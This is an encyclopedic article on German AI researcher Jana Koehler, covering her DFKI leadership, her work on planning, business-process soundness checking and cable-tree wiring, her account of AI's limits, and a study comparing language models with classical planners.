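# Jana Koehler's AI research and her public views on capabilities, regulation and risk

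## Career between research, industry and the leadership of DFKI

Jana Koehler is a German computer scientist and a professor at the Lucerne University of Applied Sciences and Arts in Switzerland. She works on AI planning and scheduling. Planning is computing a sequence of actions that leads from a described starting state to a goal. Scheduling is deciding when and in what order to run given tasks, under limits on time and resources. From February to November 2019 she was chief executive of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI). She took over the chair of artificial intelligence at Saarland University on the day she started at DFKI.

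Her views on AI are of interest mostly because she has worked on it in both universities and industry, and ran Germany's best-known AI institute for nine months. She specializes mostly in methods other than those behind today's chatbots.

According to an author note in KMU-Magazin (2026), a Swiss magazine for small and medium-sized businesses, she is researching AI methods for building digital twins (software models that mirror a real machine or process) and for supporting processes that change as they run. She leads the continuing-education course AI Management for Business Value with Leif Brandes, a marketing professor at the University of Lucerne. She also heads Hochschule Luzern's *Robocup Smart Manufacturing* project, which sends a student team to an international robotics competition. The team came third at the world championships in 2023 and 2024.

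### From Saarbrücken to Lucerne

Koehler began her career at DFKI in Saarbrücken, where she was a research assistant from 1990 to 1996, according to the release in which DFKI (2019) announced her as chief executive. *Jana Koehler*, an online bibliography of her computer science papers, lists work from 1991 onwards and dates her doctoral thesis to 1994. The thesis is about reusing old plans in planning systems that work by logical deduction. DFKI's release also lists research stays at Linköping in Sweden, Maryland and Berkeley in the United States, and Freiburg in Germany, but gives no dates for them.

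She then moved into industry, first to the Swiss lift manufacturer Schindler and later to IBM's research laboratory in Rüschlikon, near Zurich. The release gives no years for these jobs either, but her publications suggest rough dates. Her papers on lift control as a planning problem run from 1999 to 2002. From 2002 on, most of her papers concern business processes, including a 2005 article in the *IBM Systems Journal* and a 2009 demonstration of an IBM modelling tool. She is also a co-author of BPMN 2.0, a standard notation for business process diagrams, which dates from 2011.

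She then spent her first period in Lucerne, where she was a professor, according to *Jana Koehler*, her self-written profile on the site of the scientific publisher PeerJ. In November 2014 she became president of SGAICO, the AI and cognitive science group of the Swiss Informatics Society. She was also president of DFKI's alumni association, so she had kept up her ties with Saarbrücken well before she returned.

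### What she took over in 2019

DFKI, founded in 1988, is a non-profit company whose shareholders are public bodies, universities and industrial firms. Its *Company Profile* of February 2019, from around the time Koehler arrived, listed BMW, Volkswagen, SAP, Google, Microsoft's German subsidiary and Intel among the shareholders, along with the universities of Kaiserslautern, Bremen and Saarland. It reported 567 staff and 452 graduate students working on more than 250 projects, and a 2017 budget of €45.9 million.

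DFKI's purpose is to turn research into things that companies can use. Wolfgang Wahlster, Koehler's predecessor, told Humboldt Kosmos in *Applications for Industry and SMEs* (2020) that the principles for the first versions of Google Translate came from the institute. DFKI has grown a good deal since Koehler led it. Its current *Company Profile* reports about 960 staff, 600 graduate students, more than 560 projects and 29 research departments, while the 2019 edition listed 17 departments and groups.

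DFKI's funding is unusual for an institute of its standing. It has no institutional base funding, meaning no fixed yearly sum from the state to cover its running costs. Its entry in the German parliament's lobby register, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), states that both its existence and its expansion depend on winning projects. The 22 public grants in the entry for 2025, all of them project money for which DFKI has to apply, add up to about €71 million. The federal research ministry gave the largest share, some €25.5 million, followed by the economics ministry with €9.1 million and the European Commission with €8.6 million. Six German states together gave nearly €18 million for research at the sites on their territory. Commercial work is the second-largest source of income. Gifts brought in only about €350,000, nearly all of it from Intel.

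The chief executive of DFKI is responsible for an organisation of a thousand people that has to keep earning its income from ministries, states and companies. Wahlster came to the job gradually. He took the AI chair at Saarland University in 1982, played a large part in founding DFKI in 1988, served as its scientific director from the start and became chief executive in 1997. Koehler took over both the chair and the post of chief executive on 1 February 2019, after an international search that had begun in 2017.

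When Koehler took over, Walter Olthoff, the chief financial officer since 1997, stayed in post, and Wahlster remained as an adviser to the management. DFKI (2019) reported from the handover ceremony on 25 February that Wahlster considered the change well timed because the federal government was about to strengthen basic research at the national AI centres and 100 new AI professorships were on the way. In her speech, Koehler announced "Transfer Labs", a new format in which DFKI would work with industrial partners over long periods on fundamental problems in AI. She also spoke about what AI can do and the role of people.

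### November 2019 and the return to Lucerne

The arrangement lasted a little over nine months. On 7 November 2019, Koehler and the supervisory board agreed to end her appointment as managing director. The board met in Berlin the same day and named Antonio Krüger as the new chief executive. Krüger, a Saarland University professor who works on human-machine interaction, already led a DFKI department.

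DFKI (2019) published an official statement the next day, describing the decision as mutual. Koehler said in it that the first months had already brought very good results, "but there was clearly too little time for my scientific focus." Hans Aukes, who chaired the supervisory board, thanked her for excellent work and welcomed her staying on as head of a research department. The statement gives no reason other than Koehler's, and an employer's press release is weaker evidence for motives than for dates and posts. It does not mention her chair at Saarland University.

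The new department, Algorithmic Business and Production, was located in Saarbrücken (DFKI, 2019). The statement of 8 November describes it as a more industrially oriented research area, and its name fits Koehler's work before 2019 applying planning and optimisation to factories and business processes.

A search found no announcement of when she returned to Lucerne or what became of the department. The author note of early 2026 lists DFKI among her earlier posts, so she had left by then. She probably returned earlier, because the Lucerne course she leads with Brandes has run since October 2023, but she may have joined the course after it began. The lobby register entry of June 2026 lists Krüger and Helmut Ditzer as DFKI's managing directors. Wahlster is still among the seven people who represent the institute's interests in Berlin.

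### Searching a model and learning from data

Koehler's research and opinions both depend on a distinction between two ways of building an AI system. In the first, people write an explicit model of a problem and a program searches it for a solution. The second is machine learning, in which a program's behaviour comes from data instead of rules written by hand.

One example is choosing the order of a delivery van's stops, a problem similar to one that a food wholesaler in Koehler and Brandes's article for KMU-Magazin looked into. In the first approach, someone describes the problem using variables (which stop comes first, which second, and so on) and constraints, which every acceptable solution must meet, such as collecting the pallet at A before delivering it to B. They also specify a measure of quality, such as total distance. A solver, a general program not written specifically for vans,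 then uses this description to search for the best order.

The problem is difficult because there are so many possible orders. Ten stops allow 3,628,800, and the constraint about A and B removes only half of them. Twenty stops allow about 2.4 quintillion before the constraint is applied, and a computer checking a billion every second would need about 77 years to get through them.

Solvers therefore avoid checking most of them. One common method builds a route stop by stop and abandons it as soon as it breaks a constraint or is already longer than the best complete route so far. If the first three of twenty stops are enough to rule a route out, the solver can skip the roughly 356 trillion orders that begin with them. It uses estimates of the remaining distance, called heuristics, to choose where to look first. If the search finishes, it proves that no better route exists. On large problems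 the solver often has to stop sooner, with a good route and sometimes a limit on how much better the best one could be.

In AI planning, the program also has to work out which actions to take. The model lists each possible action, what must be true before it and what changes after it. For example, a forklift can pick up a pallet only if it is next to the pallet and its forks are empty. Afterwards, the pallet is on the forks. The planner chains such actions together until it reaches the goal.

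From 2016 to 2018, during her first Lucerne period, Koehler led a project in which her group wrote software for a Swiss company. The software was meant to let the company's machines compute their own control programs from a product's design, so that a factory could make very small series, or even a single item, to a customer's wishes. Hochschule Luzern's *Unterstützung und Optimierung von Design- und Produktionsprozessen durch Künstliche Intelligenz* lists heuristic search and constraint programming among the techniques.

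A solver's guarantee holds only for the model it is given. If someone forgot to include that a street is closed to vans in the morning, the solver will find the best route through the closed street. People have to describe the problem correctly, and according to Koehler's author note, one focus of her current work is the quality of the digital models that planning and scheduling programs use.

Machine learning suits problems for which nobody can write down the rules. A parcel service in the same article, for example, wanted to predict how many parcels would arrive so that it could send the right number of lorries. Developers typically start with a general mathematical function that has many adjustable numbers and feed it records of past days. The training program compares each prediction with what happened and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the developers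 test the result on days left out of the training. The forecast can be very good, but there is no proof that it is correct, and it may go wrong when conditions change, for instance when the parcel service wins a large new customer.

Large language models belong on this side of the distinction. They are machine-learning systems that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict and produce text. Further training makes them follow instructions, and developers now connect them to software tools so they can look things up, run programs and carry out tasks. One insurance company in the KMU-Magazin article uses such a system to answer its advisers' questions about products. The software retrieves the relevant documents and then generates an answer from them. Other firms in the article were looking into chatbots for customer service. Koehler and Brandes add that a chatbot must hand the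 customer over to a human adviser when it reaches its limits.

Companies often need both approaches. The parcel service can learn from past data how many parcels to expect on Monday, but it still needs a solver to work out which lorry takes which parcels, and in what order.

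## Research on planning, business processes and industrial optimisation

Koehler worked mainly on AI planning in the 1990s, on business processes in the 2000s and later on optimisation problems in factories. In all three areas, a program searches a hand-written model for a solution or for mistakes.

### A lift as a planning problem

A planner works with facts that are either true or false. A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment, and the goal is a set of facts that must be true at the end. For example, a building has three floors and one lift, which is at floor 1. Anna is waiting on floor 1 and wants to go to floor 3, while Ben is waiting on floor 3 and wants to go to floor 1. The lift can move between floors, and a passenger can board when it is at their floor and get out at their destination. The goal is that both passengers have arrived.

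Even this building has 27 possible states, since the lift can be at any of three floors and each passenger can be waiting, in the lift or at their destination. With 20 floors and 20 passengers there are about 70 billion.

A planning graph is a much smaller, rougher picture of what is possible after each step. Avrim Blum and Merrick Furst introduced it in the mid-1990s. The first layer holds the facts true at the start, the second holds every action those facts allow, the third holds every fact that could then be true, and so on. The large building has only 80 facts (20 positions for the lift and three conditions for each passenger), so no fact layer can hold more than 80.

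The planner also records which actions and facts exclude each other. In the first step, Anna can board or the lift can go to floor 3, but not both, because the lift would leave without her. After one step, "Anna is in the lift" and "the lift is at floor 3" are each possible, but not together, so Anna cannot get out at floor 3 in the second step. Continuing this way, the planner calculates that Anna can arrive in step 3 at the earliest and Ben in step 4, but that both can have arrived only after step 5.

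The planner can therefore skip all plans of fewer than five steps. Without the exclusions, both goals would seem reachable after three steps. The planner then works backwards from the goals and finds a plan: Anna boards, the lift goes to floor 3, Anna gets out while Ben boards, the lift returns to floor 1, and Ben gets out. On harder problems the exclusions miss some conflicts, so the backward search fails, and the planner adds another layer and tries again.

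Koehler's planner IPP used such graphs. Her 1997 paper with Bernhard Nebel, Jörg Hoffmann and Yannis Dimopoulos, listed in *Jana Koehler*, extended them to part of ADL, a richer language for describing actions, in which an action's effects can depend on the circumstances. For example, a single action "stop at floor 3" can let out everyone who wants that floor and let in everyone waiting there, so the model does not need separate actions for each passenger.

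IPP took part in a planning competition in Pittsburgh in 1998. The organisers described the problems in a common language, PDDL, so that different planners could work on the same ones. In *The AIPS-98 Planning Competition*, Long, Kautz and colleagues (2000), including Koehler and three other members of the IPP team, considered this an important step. Students at the University of Washington also used IPP to plan for a service robot in *CSE 473 Project 1*.

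Koehler then applied planning to real lifts, in a paper with Kilian Schuster in 2000 and another with Daniel Ottiger in 2002. The 2002 paper is about destination control, in which passengers choose their floor before they get in. An ordinary lift controller registers only that someone on floor 5 wants to go up, which is too little information to plan a whole trip. Koehler argued in 2001 that a planner could compute the best control for any situation in a building, and that engineers could add features by changing the model. Because new passengers keep arriving, her system alternated between planning and carrying out the plan.

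Any plan that delivers both passengers solves the example above, but running lifts in a real building also has costs. The 2008 planning competition run by ICAPS, the international planning conference, included a lift problem in which fast lifts had a high cost for moving and a low cost for stopping, and slow lifts had the reverse. A planner had to choose which passengers should change lifts and where.

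### Checking business processes for errors

A business process model is a diagram of the steps in a piece of work, such as handling an insurance claim, and the order in which they can happen. Software can run some of these models directly, so a mistake in the diagram can hold up a real claim. BPMN 2.0, the standard Koehler co-wrote, has symbols for the steps and for the points where work splits into branches and rejoins. A split can start several branches at once or choose one of them, and a join can wait for all the branches or let each one through as it arrives. Koehler also co-edited the proceedings of an international BPMN workshop in Lucerne in November 2011.

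Errors appear when splits and joins do not match. If the claim goes either to "pay" or to "refuse" but the next join waits for both, the process stops for good, which is called a deadlock. The opposite error occurs when the insurer checks the policy and inspects the damage at the same time, but the join lets each branch through separately. The customer may then get the same letter twice, or the process may reach its end while the inspection is still running. A model is sound if neither kind of error can occur.

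A program can check this by going through every situation the process can reach, but parallel work multiplies the number of situations. Ten parallel steps, each either finished or not, give 1,024 situations, and twenty give more than a million.

Breaking the model into fragments, each with one entry and one exit, makes it easier to check. Smaller fragments sit inside larger ones, so the whole model forms a tree. Koehler, Jussi Vanhatalo and Hagen Völzer published a refined method for building this tree in 2008. A checking program starts with the smallest fragments, replaces each sound one with a single step, and then checks the fragment around it. In the example, it checks each group of ten separately, which means about 2,000 situations instead of a million. A fragment that starts all its branches together and waits for all of them at the end doesn't need even this search, because it is sound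 if every branch is sound. When a fragment fails, the person drawing the model knows where to look for the error.

In *Instantaneous Soundness Checking of Industrial Business Process Models* (2009), Fahland, Favre and colleagues, including Koehler, tested how fast such checks are in practice. They compared the fragment method with Woflan, a tool for verifying business processes, and LoLA, a general checker for Petri nets (a mathematical notation for processes with parallel steps), using 735 models from financial services, telecommunications and other industries. A check took a few milliseconds. According to *Analysis on demand*, the longer 2011 version, that is fast enough to build checking into the modelling tool, so that people can find errors as they draw.

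The test used models from real companies, so the result on speed is fairly convincing. But soundness only concerns the flow of work, and a sound model can still leave out the inspection or send the claim to the wrong department. Kräuter, Stünkel and colleagues (2024) continued this line of work in *Instantaneous, Comprehensible, and Fixable Soundness Checking of Realistic BPMN Models*, which presents a tool that checks a BPMN model in under 500 milliseconds, explains the errors and suggests corrections.

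### Wiring a cable tree

Koehler's most detailed industrial study is about cable trees, the branching bundles of cables that carry power and data around a product. A VW Golf 7 contains 14 of them, with 1,633 cables in all. Workers in low-cost countries assemble most cable trees by hand. The Swiss company Komax builds a robot, the Zeta machine, that can assemble them automatically, but skilled technicians have to work out the order in which it plugs in the cables. That becomes impractical when customers want small batches and the wiring plan changes often.

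In *Cable tree wiring*, Koehler, Bürgler and colleagues (2021) set out to automatically compute the order in which cable ends are inserted into connectors. The connectors lie in fixed positions on a pallet, and each cable end must go into a particular hole, called a cavity. The program looks for an order that obeys the constraints and keeps the risk of trouble low. The article lists Koehler's affiliations as Saarland University and DFKI, where she had stayed on as a department head.

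Some constraints require one cable end to be plugged in before another, for instance because a cable already in place would block the robot arm. Others give a choice, for example that an end must go in before a second end or before a third. Soft constraints are preferences that the order may violate for a penalty. The machine can plug in one end of a cable, put the other end in storage and start on a different cable. If a cable is too short for this, its two ends must be plugged in one directly after the other.

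Stored cables are a nuisance because the robot arm can get caught in them. The researchers therefore gave every order a cost:

cost = k³ × S + k² × M + k × L + N

Here k is the number of insertions, S the number of cables the machine interrupts, M the largest number of cables in storage at once, L the longest wait in storage (counted in insertions) and N the number of soft constraints broken. The powers of k rank the four aims, so avoiding one more interruption always matters more than any improvement in the other three.

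A case with two cables, red and blue, is small enough to work out by hand. The four cable ends can be inserted in 24 possible orders. Without constraints, the machine could finish red and then blue, giving an objective value of zero. Now suppose that red 1 must come before blue 1, and blue 1 before red 2. Blue 2 can then go in any of four places, so only four orders remain. Blue 1 should also come before blue 2, but this constraint is soft. With k = 4, the objective value is 64S + 16M + 4L + N.

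| Order | S | M | L | N | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue 2, red 1, blue 1, red 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 149 |
| red 1, blue 2, blue 1, red 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 89 |
| red 1, blue 1, blue 2, red 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 88 |
| red 1, blue 1, red 2, blue 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 148 |

The third order is best. The machine plugs in one end of the red cable, then both ends of the blue cable, then the other end of the red one. If the red cable were too short to store after the machine plugged in its first end, no order would work, because blue 1 has to go in between the two red ends. Someone would then have to move the connectors on the pallet.

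### Why the problem is hard

The task is a variant of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities. The cavities take the place of cities, and the precedence constraints rule out some routes. The distance between two cities is fixed in the ordinary problem, but here the penalty for going from one cavity to the next depends on what the machine has already done. Moving on to a new cable adds a penalty of 1 if the current cable still has a loose end to store, and 0 if both ends are inserted. The order doesn't affect the robot's travel time, because the arm returns to the storage area after every insertion and so always covers the same total distance.

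Koehler and colleagues proved that the cable-wiring problem is NP-hard. No known method solves every case of such a problem quickly, and finding one would also give fast methods for many other well-known problems. They started from a puzzle already known to be NP-hard, in which the task is to remove as few arrows as possible from a network of points joined by arrows so that no loops remain. They turned each point into a cable with one end to plug in, and each arrow into a soft constraint. The order that breaks the fewest soft constraints then shows which arrows to remove, so a fast method for wiring cables would also solve the puzzle quickly.

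The proof relies on soft constraints, and the researchers left open how hard the problem is without them. Some restricted cases are easy. If every cable has only one end to plug in and every constraint is a strict "A before B" rule, a program can build a valid order in time proportional to the number of cables and constraints.

### Comparing the solvers

NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, so the researchers also tested solvers on realistic ones. They collected 278 cases, 205 from real production (mostly for cars) and 73 that industry specialists had constructed. Of these, 256 had a solution and the other 22 had contradictory constraints. Real cases needed 43 insertions on average, and the largest constructed ones needed 198.

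They compared seven solvers of three kinds. Constraint programming solvers repeatedly rule out choices that would break a constraint. Mixed-integer programming solvers work with equations and inequalities in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Optimization modulo theories solvers extend programs that check logical formulas so that they also look for the best solution. Each solver had five minutes per case on a modest computer with 8 GB of memory. The table shows each solver in one of its best configurations.

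| Solver | Kind | Solved, out of 256 | Of these, optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM Cplex CP | constraint programming | 256 | 146 |
| Google OR-Tools | constraint programming | 253 | 236 |
| Chuffed | constraint programming | 241 | 116 |
| IBM Cplex MIP | mixed-integer programming | 203 | 126 |
| Gurobi | mixed-integer programming | 153 | 134 |
| Microsoft Z3 | optimization modulo theories | 97 | 97 |
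| OptiMathSAT | optimization modulo theories | 26 | 26 |

Cplex CP was the only solver to find a valid order every time. OR-Tools missed three cases but proved far more of its answers optimal. Cplex CP found the best order in another 56 cases but could not prove it was optimal. Z3 does not report whether a solution is optimal, so the researchers compared the costs of its solutions with those that other solvers had proved to be the lowest.

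The ranking depends partly on how the researchers wrote the model. They kept it close to the plain description of the problem and did not tune it for each solver. They expected rewriting it to help the mixed-integer solvers in particular, and they warned against drawing wider conclusions about the solvers from this one problem. Cplex CP became part of the wiring software for Komax's machines, where five minutes is an acceptable wait for users.

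### What a solver can guarantee

A solver that finishes its search proves its answer optimal only within a small numerical tolerance, so a slightly better answer may exist. In one case, Cplex CP reported an order as optimal although it broke six more soft constraints than another solver's solution. The objective value was 129,729, and the solver's tolerance was about 13.

A solver that runs out of time may return a valid order without proving that it is the best. In *Cable Tree Wiring*, a preprint of the same study, Koehler, Bürgler and colleagues (2020) reported that on one of the largest cases, with 198 insertions, Cplex CP had a valid order after two minutes, with an objective value of about 630 million (lower is better). After 20 minutes it had reduced this to 288 million, still without proof that the order was the best. On the largest cases the gap was over 98 per cent, meaning that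 the solver could not rule out an order with an objective value less than a fiftieth as large. "Solved" in the table therefore covers any valid order, whether or not it was proved to be the best.

Approximation algorithms fall in between: they run fast even on large cases and guarantee an answer within a certain factor of the best, for example a route at most one and a half times as long as the shortest. Saller, Koehler and Karrenbauer (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Approximability Results for Traveling Salesman Problems*, collected the best known guarantees for 14 variants of the problem, along with proofs that some guarantees are impossible. The survey appeared in a journal in August 2025, according to *Jana Koehler*. Because researchers often use one name for different variants, it also introduces a uniform way of defining them, so that a company can tell whether a result applies to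 its problem.

The Gurobi solver wrongly classified one trivial case, which contained no cables, as unsolvable. Koehler and colleagues wrote a separate program to check every order against the constraints and recalculate its cost. Testing the solvers took them about a year of one person's work, much of it spent translating the model into different languages.

Such a check does not show whether the constraints themselves are right. In the cable study, the constraints came from a separate analysis of how the cables and the machine behave. Koehler and colleagues noted that a wrongly written constraint often leaves a case with no solution. A solver can quickly find a small set of conflicting constraints, but a person still has to work out which one is wrong and why.

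## What she says AI is, and what it can and cannot do

Koehler gave a short public account of AI in her speech at the DFKI handover on 25 February 2019 and a much longer one in a 2021 handbook chapter. Both came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

### The 2019 speech

Koehler said in the speech that AI makes possible systems that recognise patterns, make targeted decisions and optimise processes. Companies could then use their resources better, and technical solutions would become more flexible. In the English version from DFKI, she continued: "But people are and will remain the source of value creation."

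The part about patterns, decisions and processes is a technical claim that was uncontroversial in 2019. A parcel forecast depends on patterns in past data, a lift planner decides where the lift goes next, and the cable-wiring software improves a production process, with people setting the goal in each case.

The sentence about people is harder to test. The German original, in a 2019 DFKI newsletter, has the word *Wertschöpfung*, a business term for the value a company adds to what it buys in. As an economic forecast, the sentence could prove false, for instance if AI systems came to design, make and sell products with hardly any human work. Koehler may also have meant that people decide what is worth making, which no test of a machine could settle. She gave no argument for the claim in her ceremonial speech. Her research supports a modest version of it, since people had to work out the constraints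 before a solver could compute anything.

### Defining AI without defining intelligence

In *Zum Begriff der Künstlichen Intelligenz* ("On the concept of artificial intelligence"), Koehler (2021) explains the field to readers from the arts. She probably wrote the chapter around June and July 2020, when she last checked its web references.

She begins with Alan Turing, the English mathematician who in 1950 proposed a game for testing whether a machine can pass for a human. In the original version, an interrogator in a separate room has to tell a man from a woman, and a computer then takes the man's place. Later accounts mostly leave out the part about gender. Organisers ran the test as a competition from 1991, but researchers kept criticising it, and in Koehler's view it has become insignificant.

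The name "artificial intelligence" came from John McCarthy, one of the American researchers who met at Dartmouth College in 1956 to start the field. Koehler, who sat on a panel with him in Edinburgh forty years later, remembers him saying that perhaps he should not have suggested it. The alternative was "complex computer applications", but nobody thought it did the new field justice, and the founders were young and wanted something exciting.

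Koehler doesn't offer her own definition of intelligence, but mentions a report that lists more than 70. She then turns to the rational agent, an idea from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, which she says has shaped the last 30 years of research. An agent is rational if it perceives its environment, uses what it perceives to decide what to do, acts on those decisions, and always picks the best available action. A lift controller would be rational if it registered the waiting passengers, used that information to choose the next stop, and moved the lift there, provided no other stop would have served its goal better.

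This definition doesn't require a machine to resemble a person. People sometimes act altruistically instead of for their own benefit, for example, and so fall outside it. Koehler therefore distinguishes an intelligent computer from one that imitates human intelligence. Someone building an intelligent computer can use any method that works and doesn't need to study people. She credits much of the field's progress to this approach, because it led researchers to mathematics. She counts logic, search and machine learning as AI, and describes optimisation and statistics as branches of mathematics that supply AI with methods.

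### Where logic and learning run into trouble

In the 1980s and 1990s, many AI researchers tried to write down human knowledge as logical formulas. Koehler, who did her doctoral work on planning by logical deduction in those years, uses a famous example to show what went wrong. Nixon is a Quaker and a Republican, Quakers are pacifists, and Republicans are not. In classical logic, these statements imply both that Nixon is a pacifist and that he isn't. Ambiguous words also cause problems. "Max is a human" and "no human can fly" imply that Max can't fly, which is wrong if Max is a pilot.

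The frame problem, which McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969, concerns everything that an action does not change. When a robot takes a box from a shelf and carries it away, the box's contents stay inside and the shelf stays where it is. A program that reasons about the action has to account for this. But if the robot tilts the box, things may fall out, and if it turns abruptly, it may knock over the shelf. Every rule has any number of exceptions, and nobody can describe all the effects of an action. Koehler wrote that the problem still had no satisfactory solution.

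By 2021 machine learning had moved to the centre of the field. Koehler distinguishes three kinds:

- Unsupervised learning looks for similarities in data without examples of the right answer, such as groups of customers with similar buying habits.
- Supervised learning uses pairs of inputs and correct outputs, such as pictures with labels that name the object shown.
- Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. A self-driving car can learn to park this way, preferably in a simulation, where a failed attempt damages nothing.

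Her main example of supervised learning is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple computing units joined by weighted connections. Training adjusts the weights. If the question is whether a picture shows a deciduous tree, an output of 0.9 means "very probably" and 0.1 means "probably not".

According to Koehler, no machine-learning method can guarantee how well a system will work in use. The training data should represent the situations the system will meet, but often nobody knows how common those situations are. The world also changes after training, so developers have to monitor the system and retrain it. An attacker can also make a neural network go wrong by altering an input in ways that people don't notice.

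Her practical answer is to build a system for one specific task in a clearly limited environment. She wrote that this approach had worked well for speech recognition and was giving usable results in image processing and translation. Logic was also useful again, in programs that check the safety of technical systems using formulas with millions of variables. But success at one task was a poor predictor of success at another. IBM's Watson beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 but then failed to deliver the breakthrough in medicine that people had hoped for.

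### The four big A's

Systems that excel at one task and fail at others are often called weak AI. Strong AI, or artificial general intelligence, would equal or surpass people at everything. Koehler gives no date for it. She cites sceptics such as the roboticist Rodney Brooks as well as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects humans and machines to merge around 2045. Until then, she writes, researchers have to solve some very basic problems that have been open for decades. She calls them "the 4 big A's":

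- **Abstraction.** People move easily between levels of detail when they explain something. A neural network's knowledge sits in up to millions of connections, which people can't read, so the network's decisions remain unexplained.
- **Analogy.** People see links between things that appear unrelated, which is part of what makes them creative.
- **Argumentation.** People can justify a decision with facts and goals, take in other people's arguments, and revise their view of the world. Koehler considers this necessary for democratic decisions that those involved can accept as fair.
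- **Everyday knowledge** (*Alltagswissen*). People know roughly how objects behave and how a society works. An AI system would have to acquire such knowledge, use it, and also be able to forget it.

The list compares machines with people, which the definition of a rational agent does not do. A lift controller can choose the best stop every time without explaining its choices. The four A's are therefore obstacles to strong AI, but an AI system can be very useful without overcoming them.

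### Language models

The chapter doesn't mention large language models. A search found no later interview, talk or article in which Koehler assesses what they can do in general, so her fullest account of AI predates their spread. Her later writing is about using AI in companies.

Brandes and Koehler write in *Where AI provides concrete benefits today* that successful projects start from clearly defined decision problems and measurable goals. The page has no date, but they recommend the "AI Action Plan", an assignment from the Lucerne course, so it probably appeared after the course began in October 2023. The advice resembles what Koehler wrote in 2021 about fitting a system to a specific task.

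### A test in her own field

For several years, most studies found that language models could not plan. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) found that newer models could rival the best classical planners (*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*).

They took eight types of problem from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new tasks of each type, 360 in all, to reduce the risk that the models had seen the tasks in training. Many were very large. The largest block-stacking task had 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench, a common test for language models, and some plans ran to over 1,000 steps. Each language model received the formal description of the task, two solved examples from other types of problem and a list of common mistakes. It had no tools, so it could not run a planner or write a program to do the work. The classical planners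 had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. Any valid plan counted, however long, and a separate program called VAL checked every plan the language models produced.

The table shows how many tasks each system solved. Scorpion Maidu was the strongest classical planner in the test. For the last column, the researchers replaced every name in the tasks with a random string.

| Problem (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names |
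|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 29 | 21 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) | 23 | 38 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile (painting floor tiles) | 21 | 10 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 35 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 31 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner (collecting spanners, tightening nuts) | 30 | 45 | 45 | 44 |
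| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 27 | 30 | 34 |
| **All 360 tasks** | **234** | **205** | **245** | **231** |

The other two planners, DecStar and LAMA, solved 227 and 204 tasks. The older GPT-3.5 solved none, and GPT-4.1 solved 20. Google and OpenAI have released newer models since, so language models can probably solve more of the tasks now.

Miconic, the lift problem from Koehler's work with Schuster, is named after a Schindler lift control. All three classical planners solved all 45 tasks, and no language model did. But GPT-5 did find a valid Miconic plan with 1,729 steps, which is remarkably long for a system that writes its plan out as text.

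The random names were a test of whether the models use a problem's structure or rely on familiar words. Changing an action's name from "board" to a string of letters makes no difference to a classical planner. GPT-5 fell from 205 solved tasks to 152, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 from 157 to 93, so familiar words clearly helped them. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer tasks with the random names.

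It may still have recognised some problems from training. Corrêa and colleagues read its written reasoning and found that it consistently identified four of the eight types, such as Sokoban, from their structure alone, and never identified the other four. But its total fell by seven tasks in each group, so remembering the problems can't explain most of its success.

The classical planners need far less computing power. They typically solved their tasks within seconds on one processor core, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory. A planner therefore remains the obvious choice for a company that wants to run a lift.

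### Which of her limits still hold

Koehler's point about guarantees holds. A language model may return an invalid plan, and it may fail to find a valid one that exists. A checker like VAL catches invalid plans, so any plan that passes is correct for the given model of the problem, whatever produced it. But if every attempt fails, the checker can't show whether a valid plan exists. Corrêa and colleagues also tested only whether plans were valid. Finding the shortest plan is harder, and classical planners still have a decisive advantage there.

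Her view that useful systems have to be built for one task is now largely out of date. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose model, solved more tasks in a planning test than programs that only do planning. Her advice to clearly limit the environment has held up better. Every task in the test came with a complete description of a small world in which nothing unexpected happens. Her warning that success on one task may not transfer to another also looks sound, since the same model solved all 45 Spanner tasks but only 16 of the Rovers tasks.

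In 2021 Koehler wrote that voice assistants could not yet follow a complex conversation in which the context changes. Chatbots now do this routinely.

Planning tests leave out the frame problem by design. In the language these tests use, an action changes only what its description lists. Tilting a box empties it only if the person who wrote the description thought to include that effect. A language model can say that things may fall out of a tilted box, which is an advance on the logic programs of the 1990s. But nobody can list every effect of an action in advance, however well a model scores on the tests.

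Some of Koehler's claims about the four A's have held up better than others. On abstraction, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised Sokoban without a single familiar word, so it can separate a problem's structure from its details. This is also weak evidence of analogy, though linking a puzzle to a well-known one takes far less creativity than Koehler had in mind. Her other point about abstraction, that people can't read the knowledge in a network's connections, is still mostly true. The researchers could see from Gemini's written reasoning that it often solved block problems by putting every block on the table and starting afresh, but such text may not match the calculation that produced the answer.

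Language models can now argue well in at least one strict sense, because they can write mathematical proofs that a program can check line by line. Koehler asked for more than that. She wanted reasons that people can accept in a democratic decision, and the ability to revise one's own view of the world. A model can write that a good objection has changed its mind, but whether it had a view to change depends partly on what "having a view" means.

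The drop in scores with random names suggests that the models use some everyday knowledge about lorries and packages, although familiar words may just call up similar tasks from training. Planning tests don't measure forgetting.

Koehler wrote that weak AI can do without consciousness, but that anyone who wants to build strong AI has to ask how consciousness relates to everyday intelligence. No benchmark settles these claims either. She also asked how far AI systems should pursue goals of their own, and left the question open.

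## Her views on using AI, regulating it and its dangers

Koehler has said most about how companies use AI, much less about regulating it, and least about its dangers.

### Small companies in 2017

In February 2017, Koehler said that large companies could buy AI technologies as software packages, but that small and medium-sized Swiss firms often lacked the money, knowledge and staff to adapt the programs to their needs. In the article that quotes her, Hochschule Luzern explained that the licence is only part of the cost, because a company also has to train the software, connect it to its IT systems and fit it into its employees' work.

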